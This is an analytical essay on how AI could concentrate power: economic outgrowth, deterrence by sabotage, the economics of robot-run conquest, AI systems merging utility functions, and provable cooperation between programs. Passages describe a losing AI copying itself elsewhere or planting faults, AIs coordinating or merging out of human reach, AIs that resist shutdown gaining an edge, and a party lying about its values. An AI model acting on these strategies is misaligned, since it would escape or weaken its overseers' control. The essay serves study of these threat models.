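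No country can make everything it needs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and chip production as a whole depends on many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. He thinks a country might accept this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within weeks or months. But in his equation a smaller economy also grows more slowly. If output in the example did not recover, the leader would need 45 years rather than 15 to reach an 86 per cent share. Gradual decoupling, which Davidson finds more plausible, would avoid most of this loss.

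### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure that his argument holds if rivals can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can buy them, take them apart or hire people who understand them. Japan and China both grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

AI might spread in the same way, because it is most valuable in combination with factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the leading country. American companies would make money by selling AI that helped German workers build better robots in German factories, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do that, or a bloc determined to stay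 ahead of authoritarian rivals.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Davidson's essay, argued that copying would be far too slow. If an intelligence explosion made research 100 times faster in one country, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still work at human speed, and by the time they understood a product, it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop, because AI systems would have replaced the people who knew the secrets.

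Davidson replied that if AI made invention 100 times faster, it should make copying faster too, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. But Kokotajlo was assuming that only one country had superintelligence for several months, while Davidson was assuming that the others had nearly as good AI or could buy access to the leader's.

Davidson then granted that the others might well fail to keep up if they were six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion. He still expected them to get comparable AI once software progress ran out, and they could then catch up if building a robot economy took many more years. Kokotajlo thought the leader would have more than half of the useful economy by then. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly robots and factories could produce more of themselves.

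Whether a single company could outgrow the world depends on the same uncertainty. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at roughly $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would exceed that after nine doublings, when it would have $512 trillion. If it expected to lose its monopoly on the best AI after nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally guessed that doubling would take about a year just after AGI arrived. He later decided that a company might have considerably better AI by the time it needed to expand, but he would still bet against its succeeding.

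Even if one power gained an economic lead, it might not last, because growth has to slow as technology approaches its physical limits, and laggards could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

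### Would rivals let it happen?

Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that rivals would intervene by force. This is a large omission, because a country that is being outgrown still has its army and perhaps nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this point when Winter-Levy raised it with him. If Fearon is right, an outgrown nuclear power could still refuse orders on anything it considered vital. The faster-growing power would then end up in charge only if it also found a way to neutralise the other side's weapons.

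A lagging power might act before a rival can defeat or outgrow it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the prediction against its critics. Possible methods range from cyberattacks and cable cutting to missile strikes on data centres.

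Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely China would be to deter the United States if the United States were ahead in developing superintelligence. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence would work.

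On the same figures, there is about a 17 per cent chance that the attacks would cause the delay and the United States would not back down. That is uncomfortably high for a confrontation between nuclear powers, though all three of Delaney's estimates are personal judgements.

He suggests that China might hesitate because it fears escalation or expects to keep up by stealing or copying American models. It would also have no obvious moment to act, since AI capabilities increase gradually. Choosing a moment would be even harder for a country that was being outgrown. In the example with economies of 60 and 40, the leader's share reaches only 69 per cent after ten years, and the smaller economy has grown by two-thirds. The leader's share then rises to 86 per cent in the next five years and to 93 per cent in the year after that. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only before the leader has trained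 its most capable systems. For most of the time it could still act, the laggard would be getting richer and would have much to lose by starting a fight.

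## Would conquest pay if machines did the work?

A power strong enough to defeat its rivals might still gain little by occupying their territory. Conquerors of industrial countries have needed the inhabitants to keep working, and several political scientists argue that this makes modern economies poor targets. AI systems and robots could do the work instead, which would change what a conqueror could take and what it would spend on keeping control.

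### The conqueror's accounts

Suppose a country produces *Y* a year. War and occupation reduce this by a fraction *d*, and the conqueror takes a share *s* of the rest. It spends *G* a year on troops, police and officials, and the war itself costs *F*. After *T* years its profit is

*T* × [*s*(1 − *d*)*Y* − *G*] − *F*

While people do the work, *s* has to stay well below 1, because they need food and housing.

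In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the part in square brackets, the yearly surplus from an occupied industrial country. He left out the cost of the war, sanctions by other states, and strategic benefits such as removing a hostile neighbour. As Brooks (1999) points out in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Liberman accepted that conquest typically doesn't pay once one counts the war and the reactions of rival states.

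### Occupations that made a profit

Liberman compared five occupations and concluded that resistance depends largely on how ruthless the occupier is. He judged that conquest paid for Germany in western Europe during the Second World War, for Japan in its empire between 1910 and 1945, and for the Soviet Union in eastern Europe. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism would make conquering any industrial country unprofitable, because workers would strike, sabotage machinery or work slowly, and the occupier would spend its gains on controlling them.

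France is the best example of how much an occupier could take. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged it 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the German authorities could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. The charge fell to 300 million in 1941 and rose to 500 million by 1943. Germany also took 92 per cent of France's oil and so much food that adults had to live on 1,500 calories a day. French prisoners and conscripts working for Germany came to about a tenth of the French labour force.

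In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) estimate that the payments alone required France to cut its consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. They think this was probably the most an occupier could take from a state it left intact. By comparison, the reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931 came to 83 per cent of one year's output (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008), or about 9 per cent a year, and Germans considered even that crippling.

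Liberman found two failures, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation in 1923. France and Belgium had sent troops into the Ruhr to collect coal, and German miners and railwaymen refused to work for them. He blamed both on occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

Liberman also thought that modern conditions favoured the occupier. People in cities don't grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between work and starvation. Cameras, microphones and databases help the police more than a resistance movement. Rich countries also have more to take. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

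Liberman's evidence is weakest for the period after 1945. Brooks cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, which put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that, or nearly 2 per cent of national product. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by estimating the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that these allies spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, which added to Soviet strength. Brooks doubts that the armies were worth the money, since it was unclear whether Czechoslovak, Hungarian or Polish troops would have fought loyally for Moscow.

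Brooks also objects to Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered, and a population that barely resists an invasion may also barely resist an occupation. Germany conquered France in six weeks but never conquered Britain, where an occupation would probably have met much more resistance. If AI gave an attacker far better weapons, the attacker could take countries that earlier conquerors could not, and their people might be harder to control than the French were.

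In a sceptical review, *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asked whether conquest was profitable in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. This objection is weaker because none of these was a rich industrial economy, and Liberman expected poor territories to be less profitable.

### Why a modern economy is hard to capture

The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued in the 1980s that states could grow rich by trading, and that conquering a trading partner destroyed a market. He later added that wealth had become more mobile. An army can seize farmland, but skilled people can leave, and money can move even faster. Brooks recounts that when Saddam Hussein's forces ransacked the computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the banks' cash had already gone abroad electronically.

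Brooks doubts that flight alone would make much difference, because a quick and ruthless invader can close the borders. He is more interested in the skilled workers who stay. Even if they don't resist, they are hard to supervise. A foreman can see whether a labourer is digging, but he can't tell whether an engineer staring out of a window is working. The conqueror therefore has to watch such workers closely, which tends to reduce innovation. Investors also become reluctant to finance new ideas, because the conqueror could confiscate the proceeds. Shipping the machinery home would not help if only its former operators knew how to run and repair it.

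The spread of production across borders reduces the gain further. A conqueror that might once have captured everything it needed to build a car might now capture only a transmission factory, with the engines made in a second country and the body panels in a third. It could sell the transmissions, but foreign buyers would look for a safer supplier, and the parent company would stop upgrading the plant.

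Firms can also buy foreign assets that armies once seized. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so the United States already had much of what it could have gained by invading.

Brooks thinks none of these arguments is decisive by itself, and he admits that he cannot test them properly because hardly anyone has conquered an advanced economy since 1945. The case against Liberman is therefore mostly deductive. The evidence for Liberman's view comes from economies that ran on coal, steel and factory labour.

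### What machines would change

Machines would make the biggest difference to *s*, the share of output that a conqueror could take. The Ruhr miners resisted mainly by refusing to work, which would be useless against an occupier whose robots could dig the coal. The occupier would also not have to spend a large part of the output on keeping a workforce alive and working.

The loss of production, *d*, would fall if AI could supply the expertise. Most of what Brooks wrote about knowledge workers assumes that the conqueror cannot replace them. If an AI could run an unfamiliar factory, the conqueror would not need the local engineers or have to find out what they were thinking. Getting parts made in other countries would still be a problem, however capable the AI was.

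*G*, the cost of control, would fall too. The cameras and microphones Liberman described still needed people to watch and listen, but AI could follow every conversation and movement without a large staff. Robot police would not need home leave or have families to mourn them, and they would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, argued that a conqueror could not control a modern society without banning the computers, photocopiers and foreign publications on which its economy depended. If the economy ran without the inhabitants, the conqueror could deny them these things with little economic harm.

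These changes would be dangerous for the conquered population. Germany had some reason to keep French workers alive, because it wanted what they made. A conqueror with enough robots would have no such reason, and feeding the inhabitants would become a pure expense.

The most valuable targets would also change. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay, is about how countries that build no frontier AI can bargain for access to it. It includes chip production, sites and electricity for data centres, and the ability to manufacture robots and medicines among the assets likely to keep their value. Although the essay is not about invasion, an invader might want the same assets. Sites and power stations stay where they are and need few local people. Germany's or Japan's manufacturing skill would be worth capturing only while AI could not reproduce it.

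Oil provides a partial test, because an oilfield employs few people for the wealth it produces. If dependence on local workers were all that held conquerors back, powerful countries should still be seizing oilfields. But they no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract, and *Crude Calculations* (2021) argues that existing theories cannot explain why. It proposes an explanation based on the conqueror's own productivity. Higher productivity affects the profit from conquest in opposing ways, and one of them is that it raises the opportunity cost. For example, a robot guarding a foreign pipeline can't build anything at home, and the more it could have built there, the more output is lost.

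### An illustrative balance

The figures below are invented and only show how the terms interact. The target produces 100 a year before the war, and the conqueror holds it for ten years.

| | Local people do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output after the war | 60 | 60 |
| Upkeep of machines | 5 | 15 |
| Support for the population | 35 | 10 |
| Policing and administration | 12 | 4 |
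| Yearly surplus | 8 | 31 |
| Surplus over ten years | 80 | 310 |
| Cost of the war | 100 | 100 |
| Profit or loss | −20 | +210 |

With local labour, the occupation makes a surplus every year but never repays the cost of the war, leaving a loss of 20. With machines, it makes a profit of 210. Lower policing costs account for 80 of the 230 improvement. The other 150 is the saving on supporting the population, minus the extra upkeep of the machines.

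Cheaper policing alone would make this conquest profitable, raising the result from −20 to +60 even if people still did all the work. AI surveillance may well arrive before robots can run a whole economy, so the incentive to conquer could change before then.

The conqueror chooses to give the population the 10 shown in the second column. If it gave them nothing, it would gain another 100 over the ten years.

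### Why it might still lose money

The calculation assumes that 60 per cent of the target's output survives the war. A data centre is hard to capture intact because its owners can wipe the software, wreck the cooling or blow up the power supply before they leave. If upkeep stays at a quarter of output and the other costs do not change, at least 32 per cent of output must survive for the conqueror to break even. If only 20 per cent survives, it loses 90. A government that could credibly threaten to destroy its own chip factories would therefore be less worth invading, though it would have to be willing to ruin its own economy.

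Defenders would have robots too. If these tripled the cost of the war to 300, the profit would shrink to 10. The robots could also keep fighting during the occupation. Liberman's ruthless occupiers succeeded because people fear hunger and death, but threats of either would not deter a hidden machine programmed to sabotage railways. A resistance movement would no longer need many brave volunteers, but it would need electricity, spare parts and somewhere to repair its machines, which an occupier could look for.

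Growth at home might be a better investment than conquest. In the example, the conqueror spends 100 on a war to get 31 a year. A 31 per cent return would be extraordinary today, but if an economy of robots could double every year, as some forecasts of one power outgrowing its rivals assume, the same 100 spent on factories at home would return 100 per cent. Robots would then be better used at home than in a war, at least until the home economy ran short of land, energy or some component that only the rival could make. The temptation to conquer may therefore be weakest while growth is fastest and increase as physical limits slow it.

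Other states can shorten the occupation or make it more expensive. Brooks notes that most conquests in the second half of the twentieth century led to substantial economic sanctions. Iraq held Kuwait for seven months before a coalition drove it out, and Germany held France for four years. If outsiders expelled the conqueror in the example after three years, it would have collected 93 and spent 100. Automation does not prevent outside intervention and might even provoke it, because a conqueror that could use captured factories without needing their workers would become more threatening with each victory.

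A country with much better AI may also get what it wants without sending troops. Leicht suggests that other countries could offer sites, electricity or funding for American data centres in return for access to the AI those centres run. For the United States, that would be like owning much of Canadian industry without having to occupy Canada.

Access of this kind may not last. Leicht recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in effect cutting off global access to its Claude Fable 5 model. He expects countries that fall far behind to have little military or industrial weight and to be subject to the wishes of stronger ones. Such a country would no longer be a power, even though nobody had occupied it.

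If trade in chips, energy and AI broke down altogether, conquest would become more attractive relative to trade. Liberman thought wars of expansion become more likely as protectionism spreads, because an expansionist state then has less trade to lose. Brooks's argument also depends on open markets, since American firms could not have bought their way into a closed Canadian economy.

### Seizing another AI's hardware

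If the powers are AI systems acting for themselves, the prize may consist mostly of computers, and there may be no population to feed or police. A chip runs whatever software its holder loads, so a winner that captured intact, compatible chips could get full use from them, compared with the half that Liberman allowed for a conquered country.

But the losing AI could escape more easily than any human workforce. It might copy itself to computers elsewhere before the attackers arrived, much as the Kuwaiti deposits left for foreign banks. The attacker would then hold the hardware while its rival kept running elsewhere. Or the losing AI could stay and plant faults that would take a long time to find. A cautious winner might have to test every component of the captured machines, or scrap equipment it could not trust.

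Captured chips also wear out and become obsolete within years. The winner would need the international chip supply chain to replace them, and without it a seized data centre would be much like Brooks's transmission factory. The loser's software and research might be worth more than its chips, but a hacker could copy both without a conquest.

An AI might attack even if it expected no economic gain. Liberman deliberately excluded the value of removing a hostile neighbour, and between AI powers that could be the main motive. An attacker that wanted only safety would have no use for the rival's data centres and could destroy them, so the defender's threat to wreck its own hardware would not deter it. It would also have no occupation to pay for.

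## How would two AIs merge, and what would the result want?

Two AI systems that fear each other could end their rivalry without destroying anything if each could replace itself. In 2008, Dai proposed that they jointly build a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it, leaving neither original with the means to fight.

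### From company mergers to values handshakes

Dai expected AIs to merge more readily than companies do, because merging would not bring them the agency costs of a larger company. A newly built AI would have only the aims its builders gave it. The builders would need to check its design only once, during construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than finding out what code an existing rival was running.

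He also considered minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that each one did. Groups might keep uniting this way until only two were left. The process could then stop short of a singleton, because no third party would remain.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a kind of merger now known as a values handshake. AI A wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and AI B wants thumbtacks. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single AI that aims for a 60–40 mix. They avoid the damage of a war, and the risk that the winner ends up too weak to resist another rival or that the loser destroys what it cannot keep.

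A treaty that divided the universe would avoid the war too, but Alexander thought a merger would use resources better. Suppose that in one region A could make 10 units of paperclips or B could make 4 units of thumbtacks, and in a second region A could make 4 or B could make 10. If they split both regions 60–40, A gets 8.4 units and B gets 5.6. A merged AI could make paperclips in the first region and thumbtacks in the second, producing 10 units of each. Two separate AIs might reach the same result by trading, but they would have to haggle over it, and they would not be united against a third power.

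### Why add the utilities together?

A weighted average is one of many ways to combine two goals. The argument for it comes from economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi tried to justify utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. His theorem about societies applies equally well to a pair of AIs.

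If two AIs, A and B, merge, the merged AI will maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, provided two premises hold. The first is that A, B and the merged AI all rank gambles by expected utility. The second, the Pareto condition, is that when one option is at least as good as another for both A and B, the merged AI ranks it at least as high, and ranks it higher if either of them strictly prefers it.

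Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this by dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work here. Give each AI a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best, and give the merged AI a utility of 0 when both originals get their worst. Now take a plan worth 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads, they carry out the plan. Tails, both get 0.
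- Heads, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0. Tails, A gets 0 and B gets 0.5.

A expects 0.3 from either toss and B expects 0.25, so neither prefers one to the other. By the Pareto condition, the merged AI must be indifferent too. The plan must therefore be worth as much to it as A's 0.6 alone plus B's 0.5 alone. When B's outcome stays the same, the merged AI has to rank options as A does, so A's 0.6 alone is worth 0.6 times some constant, which is A's weight. The same reasoning gives B's weight, so the plan is worth 0.6 times A's weight plus 0.5 times B's.

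Philosophers dispute the premises when they are applied to a whole society, but the Pareto condition is harder to reject for two negotiating AIs, because if both preferred another design, they would build that one instead.

An objection from the economist Peter Diamond applies better to AIs. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both options the same score, but an AI that might get nothing would care whether there was a toss.

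### How 60–40 can become 100–0

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify how much weight the merged AI should give to each original AI's utility function. Setting the weights equal to each AI's odds of victory can leave the weaker AI with nothing, even though that choice seems natural.

Suppose A values the universe by the share *x* that becomes paperclips, B values it by the share 1 − *x* that becomes thumbtacks, and all resources suit both purposes equally well. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, the merged AI maximises

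0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This is largest when *x* is 1, so the merged AI makes only paperclips. It would do the same if A's weight were 51 per cent. If the weights were equal, the merged AI would be indifferent between all divisions. B could instead have a 40 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, so it would refuse to merge unless war were extremely destructive.

It is easy to mistake the weights in a merged utility function for shares of resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, represents values as vectors and adds them in proportion to power. If a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, the sum is (2, 1), which he takes to mean that two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips and one-third to staples. But an AI that used those numbers as the weights in its utility function would make only paperclips, unless a staple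 took less than half as many resources to make as a paperclip.

The problem arises because A and B are assumed to value each additional unit as much as the last. If each valued its share at the square root of its size, the same 60–40 weights would give A 69 per cent of the resources. If each used the logarithm instead, A would get 60 per cent. The weighted sum also works in the example with two regions, because the weights are not uneven enough to override the difference in what each region is good for.

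Tomasik points out that two AIs with completely opposed, linear goals are indifferent between a guaranteed share and an equal chance of winning everything. They gain from merging only by avoiding the losses of a war. So the weighted sum fails in a case where the AIs had relatively little reason to merge.

Even so, they could not safely ignore the problem. If they merged with 60–40 weights and the new AI then discovered how to make twice as many thumbtacks from the same metal, it would switch entirely to thumbtacks, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6. Either original could end up with nothing it wanted, depending on what the new AI discovered.

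### Repairing the deal

The AIs could set the weights by lottery. With a 60 per cent chance that only paperclips count and a 40 per cent chance that only thumbtacks do, each AI would have the same prospects as in the war, without the destruction. The losing AI could not then go to war, as a country that lost a die roll might, because the merged AI would already hold all the resources when it made the draw.

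Whether the AIs would prefer a lottery to a division depends on how they value partial success. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, so it would rather toss a coin for everything. He thinks such agents are rare. An AI that values its share in proportion to the share's square root would much prefer a division. If everything is worth 1 to it, a guaranteed 60 per cent is worth about 0.77, while a 60 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.6.

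They could instead write a physical division into the design, reserving 60 per cent of all resources for paperclips. Neither would risk ending up with nothing, and A would not lose its share because of a discovery about thumbtacks. But splitting every resource 60–40 would give up the advantage of specialisation, and in the two-region example it would return them to 8.4 and 5.6 units.

A third option is to maximise a product, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. The weighted version for A and B is

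*x*⁰·⁶ × (1 − *x*)⁰·⁴

It equals 0.500 for an even split, reaches its maximum of 0.510 at a 60–40 split, and is 0 if either side gets everything. With two regions, maximising it still leads to full specialisation, which keeps the gain that a fixed division would lose.

Nash's original version has no weights and multiplies the two sides' gains from making a deal. If each AI would lose 10 per cent of the universe by fighting, A can expect 50 per cent without a deal and B can expect 30 per cent, and the product is again largest when A gets 60 per cent. If A would lose only 5 per cent and B 15 per cent, A gets 65 per cent. An AI that would lose more by fighting therefore gets a worse deal, even if its chance of winning is the same.

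Harsanyi's theorem implies that the product must have a drawback of its own. Suppose an AI that maximises an unweighted product can either make 5 units of each good for certain or take a gamble in which a coin flip decides which good it makes 12 units of, and it makes none of the other. Both originals would prefer the gamble, because each expects 6 units from it. The merged AI would refuse it, because the product would be 0 either way.

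A and B could avoid this by calculating the product only once, from their expected results under each complete plan, before they build anything. The gamble then scores 6 × 6 = 36 against 25 for the safe option. The merged AI would have to stick to the plan afterwards, even if recalculating the product once the outcome was known would favour sharing. Nash's rule is therefore better suited to choosing the deal than to guiding the merged AI's later decisions.

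The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), suggests instead changing the utility functions very slightly, so that each set of weights picks out a single division. Suppose A and B agreed to value a share *s* at *s* − 0.01*s*² instead of *s*. A weight of 50.1 per cent on A's utility would then give A 60 per cent of the resources. But a weight of just over 50.5 per cent would give A everything, so the AIs would have to set the weights extremely precisely.

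### When the two AIs disagree about the facts

Dai assumed in 2008 that the merged AI would average the originals' beliefs as well as their goals. Critch showed that if A and B still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, this approach can miss a deal that both would prefer. To avoid that, the merged AI has to judge A's interests by A's beliefs and B's interests by B's, and give more weight over time to the one whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

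After each observation, the merged AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. The products are 0.40 and 0.10, so the weights become 80 and 20 per cent. If the event had not occurred, they would have become 20 and 80. Each party therefore expects its own weight to average 68 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it starts with, so both are willing to sign.

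Critch compares this to settling a bet. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing.

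A robot with fixed weights would not do this. It would split the cake if Alice's weight were between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise give the whole cake to the same person whatever colour it saw. Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct only when both parties have the same beliefs.

Small disagreements can add up. If A gives each of 200 unrelated events a probability of 0.6, B gives each 0.5, and 120 of them happen, A's weight rises from 50 to 98 per cent. The merged AI, which at first served both equally, would then serve A almost exclusively, even though B had considered the terms favourable.

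AIs that shared all their evidence might not disagree about the facts for long. Tomasik expects highly rational agents to reach the same factual beliefs, so their conflicts would come mainly from differences in values. If only one AI had made certain observations, the other might offer it extra weight in exchange for the information. Critch mentions this possibility but leaves open how such a trade would work.

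### Setting the weights

Utility has no natural unit. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would behave as before, but its goals would count ten times as much in a weighted sum. In the example with opposed linear goals and 60–40 weights, B would go from getting nothing to getting the whole universe. So the parties must agree on a scale as well as weights. Tomasik sets losing the contest at 0 and winning it at 100 for everyone. Nash's product does not depend on the scale, because multiplying B's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

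A common scale favours AIs that are easy to satisfy. If B wanted only 1 per cent of the universe and valued that at 1, a weight of 1 per cent would be enough to get it, because giving B its share would add 0.01 to the weighted sum and subtract only 0.0099 from A's part.

This gives B a reason to lie. Suppose B wants as much as it can get and has a weight of 40 per cent. If it claimed that 65 per cent of the universe would satisfy it, the merged AI would give it that share, whereas an honest B would get nothing. Critch lists honesty among the problems he leaves unsolved, and notes that a party might also exaggerate what it could get without a deal.

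His result also does not ensure that both sides would accept the terms. An AI that served only A would satisfy his conditions, because nobody could make B better off without making A worse off. The parties would still have to find a deal that gave each at least as much as it could get alone.

Tomasik thinks that such deals inevitably depend on power, meaning each side's chance of winning if the contest continued. That chance depends partly on its potential to grow, so a weak but fast-growing party should not settle early for too little. Bargaining leverage can matter too. For example, if a staple maximiser could fit paperclips inside its staples without giving up any staples, it could offer to do so in return for more than its share of the resources.

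The potential gains are largest when each side cares most about different things. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI, with equal chances of success. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and the welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If they fight, the expected value for each side is 50 out of 100. But the welfarists could remove mainly the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keep some of every species. Both sides might value that outcome at 60.

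If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the deal would change. Using an invented curve for the possible compromises, Tomasik finds that Nash's product is largest when the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Compared with fighting, the welfarists, who are the weaker side, gain about 14 and the ecologists gain about 8.

With more than two AIs, the order in which they join can matter. If A and B merged on equal terms and C then merged with the result on equal terms, C would have half the weight and A and B a quarter each, so each AI would want to join last. Recalculating all the weights from what each AI originally brought would remove that incentive.

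A merged AI would give outsiders no weight unless one of the AIs that formed it cared about them. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves through law, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace. It adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that does not. If merging made AIs much stronger, the ones under human control would be at a disadvantage.

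### What if an AI has no utility function?

All of this assumes that each AI has a utility function it can separate from the rest of its workings. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If they don't, proposing that AIs merge their utility functions is not much better than proposing that people do so. In a neural network, whatever ranks outcomes may be spread across millions of connections that also do other jobs.

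In one of several replies, Dai suggested in 2019 that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and build a successor that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without having to write the values down as a formula. He expected AIs that could separate their values in this way to merge and outcompete any that could not.

In the discussion under the 2023 post, he argued that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable representation of their values. This would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want, and would make coordination easier. He added that even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. The closest human equivalent is having and raising children, which he thought would take far more resources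 and be less effective. He also expected AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, to have an advantage in both respects, which he considered bad for safety.

The argument from competition is the weakest of these. It works only if merging brings a large advantage and AIs with separable values are nearly as capable as the rest. Protection from manipulation is a better reason to expect explicit values, since an AI would benefit from it even if it never merged. But rivals might attack the AI before it could rebuild itself with explicit values.

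The idea of a negotiated successor is more convincing, because people reach compromises without having utility functions, and states have formed unions. But it gives up much of the precision that made merging attractive. If A's preferences do not fit expected utility theory, Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies, and no set of weights fully describes what A and B have agreed. They would have to specify the compromise through examples, training or written principles, and the successor might interpret these in ways that neither intended.

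## Can rival AIs prove to each other what they will do?

Mergers and treaties both fail if one side agrees to the terms and then ignores them. Governments rely on inspectors, courts and reputation to guard against this, with mixed results between great powers. AI systems might have another option, because an AI is a computer program that a rival could in principle read to work out what it would do.

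Suppose two AI powers agree to scrap their weapons on the same day. If both comply, each gains 2, and if both cheat, each gains nothing. If only one cheats, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. Each power does better by 1 if it cheats, whatever the other side does, so both cheat and gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a power that has disarmed may not get a second round in which to retaliate.

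### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs can read each other's code before they act. The simplest way to sustain cooperation is to submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing programs.

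He also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the disarmament example, that minimum is 0. Programs could therefore hold B to a deal in which B always complies and A complies only half the time. A's expected payoff would be 2.5 and B's only 0.5, but B would get 0 or less by switching to a different program. Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium. Because readable code can enforce many different deals, the parties still have to agree on one.

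Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change to one of them, such as an added comment, makes them defect against each other. AIs from different laboratories would never have identical code, so they could not cooperate this way.

### Proofs instead of perfect copies

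A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it. If the probability is 10 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about ten steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate, because the last program simulated cooperates and each earlier one copies it. An opponent that always cheats would exploit the program one time in ten.

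*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, breaks the deadlock. It says that if a system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", it can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

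1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperate.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and the system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of logic. But Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous, because it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could exploit them. They designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot would therefore not cooperate with a power that disarmed unconditionally.

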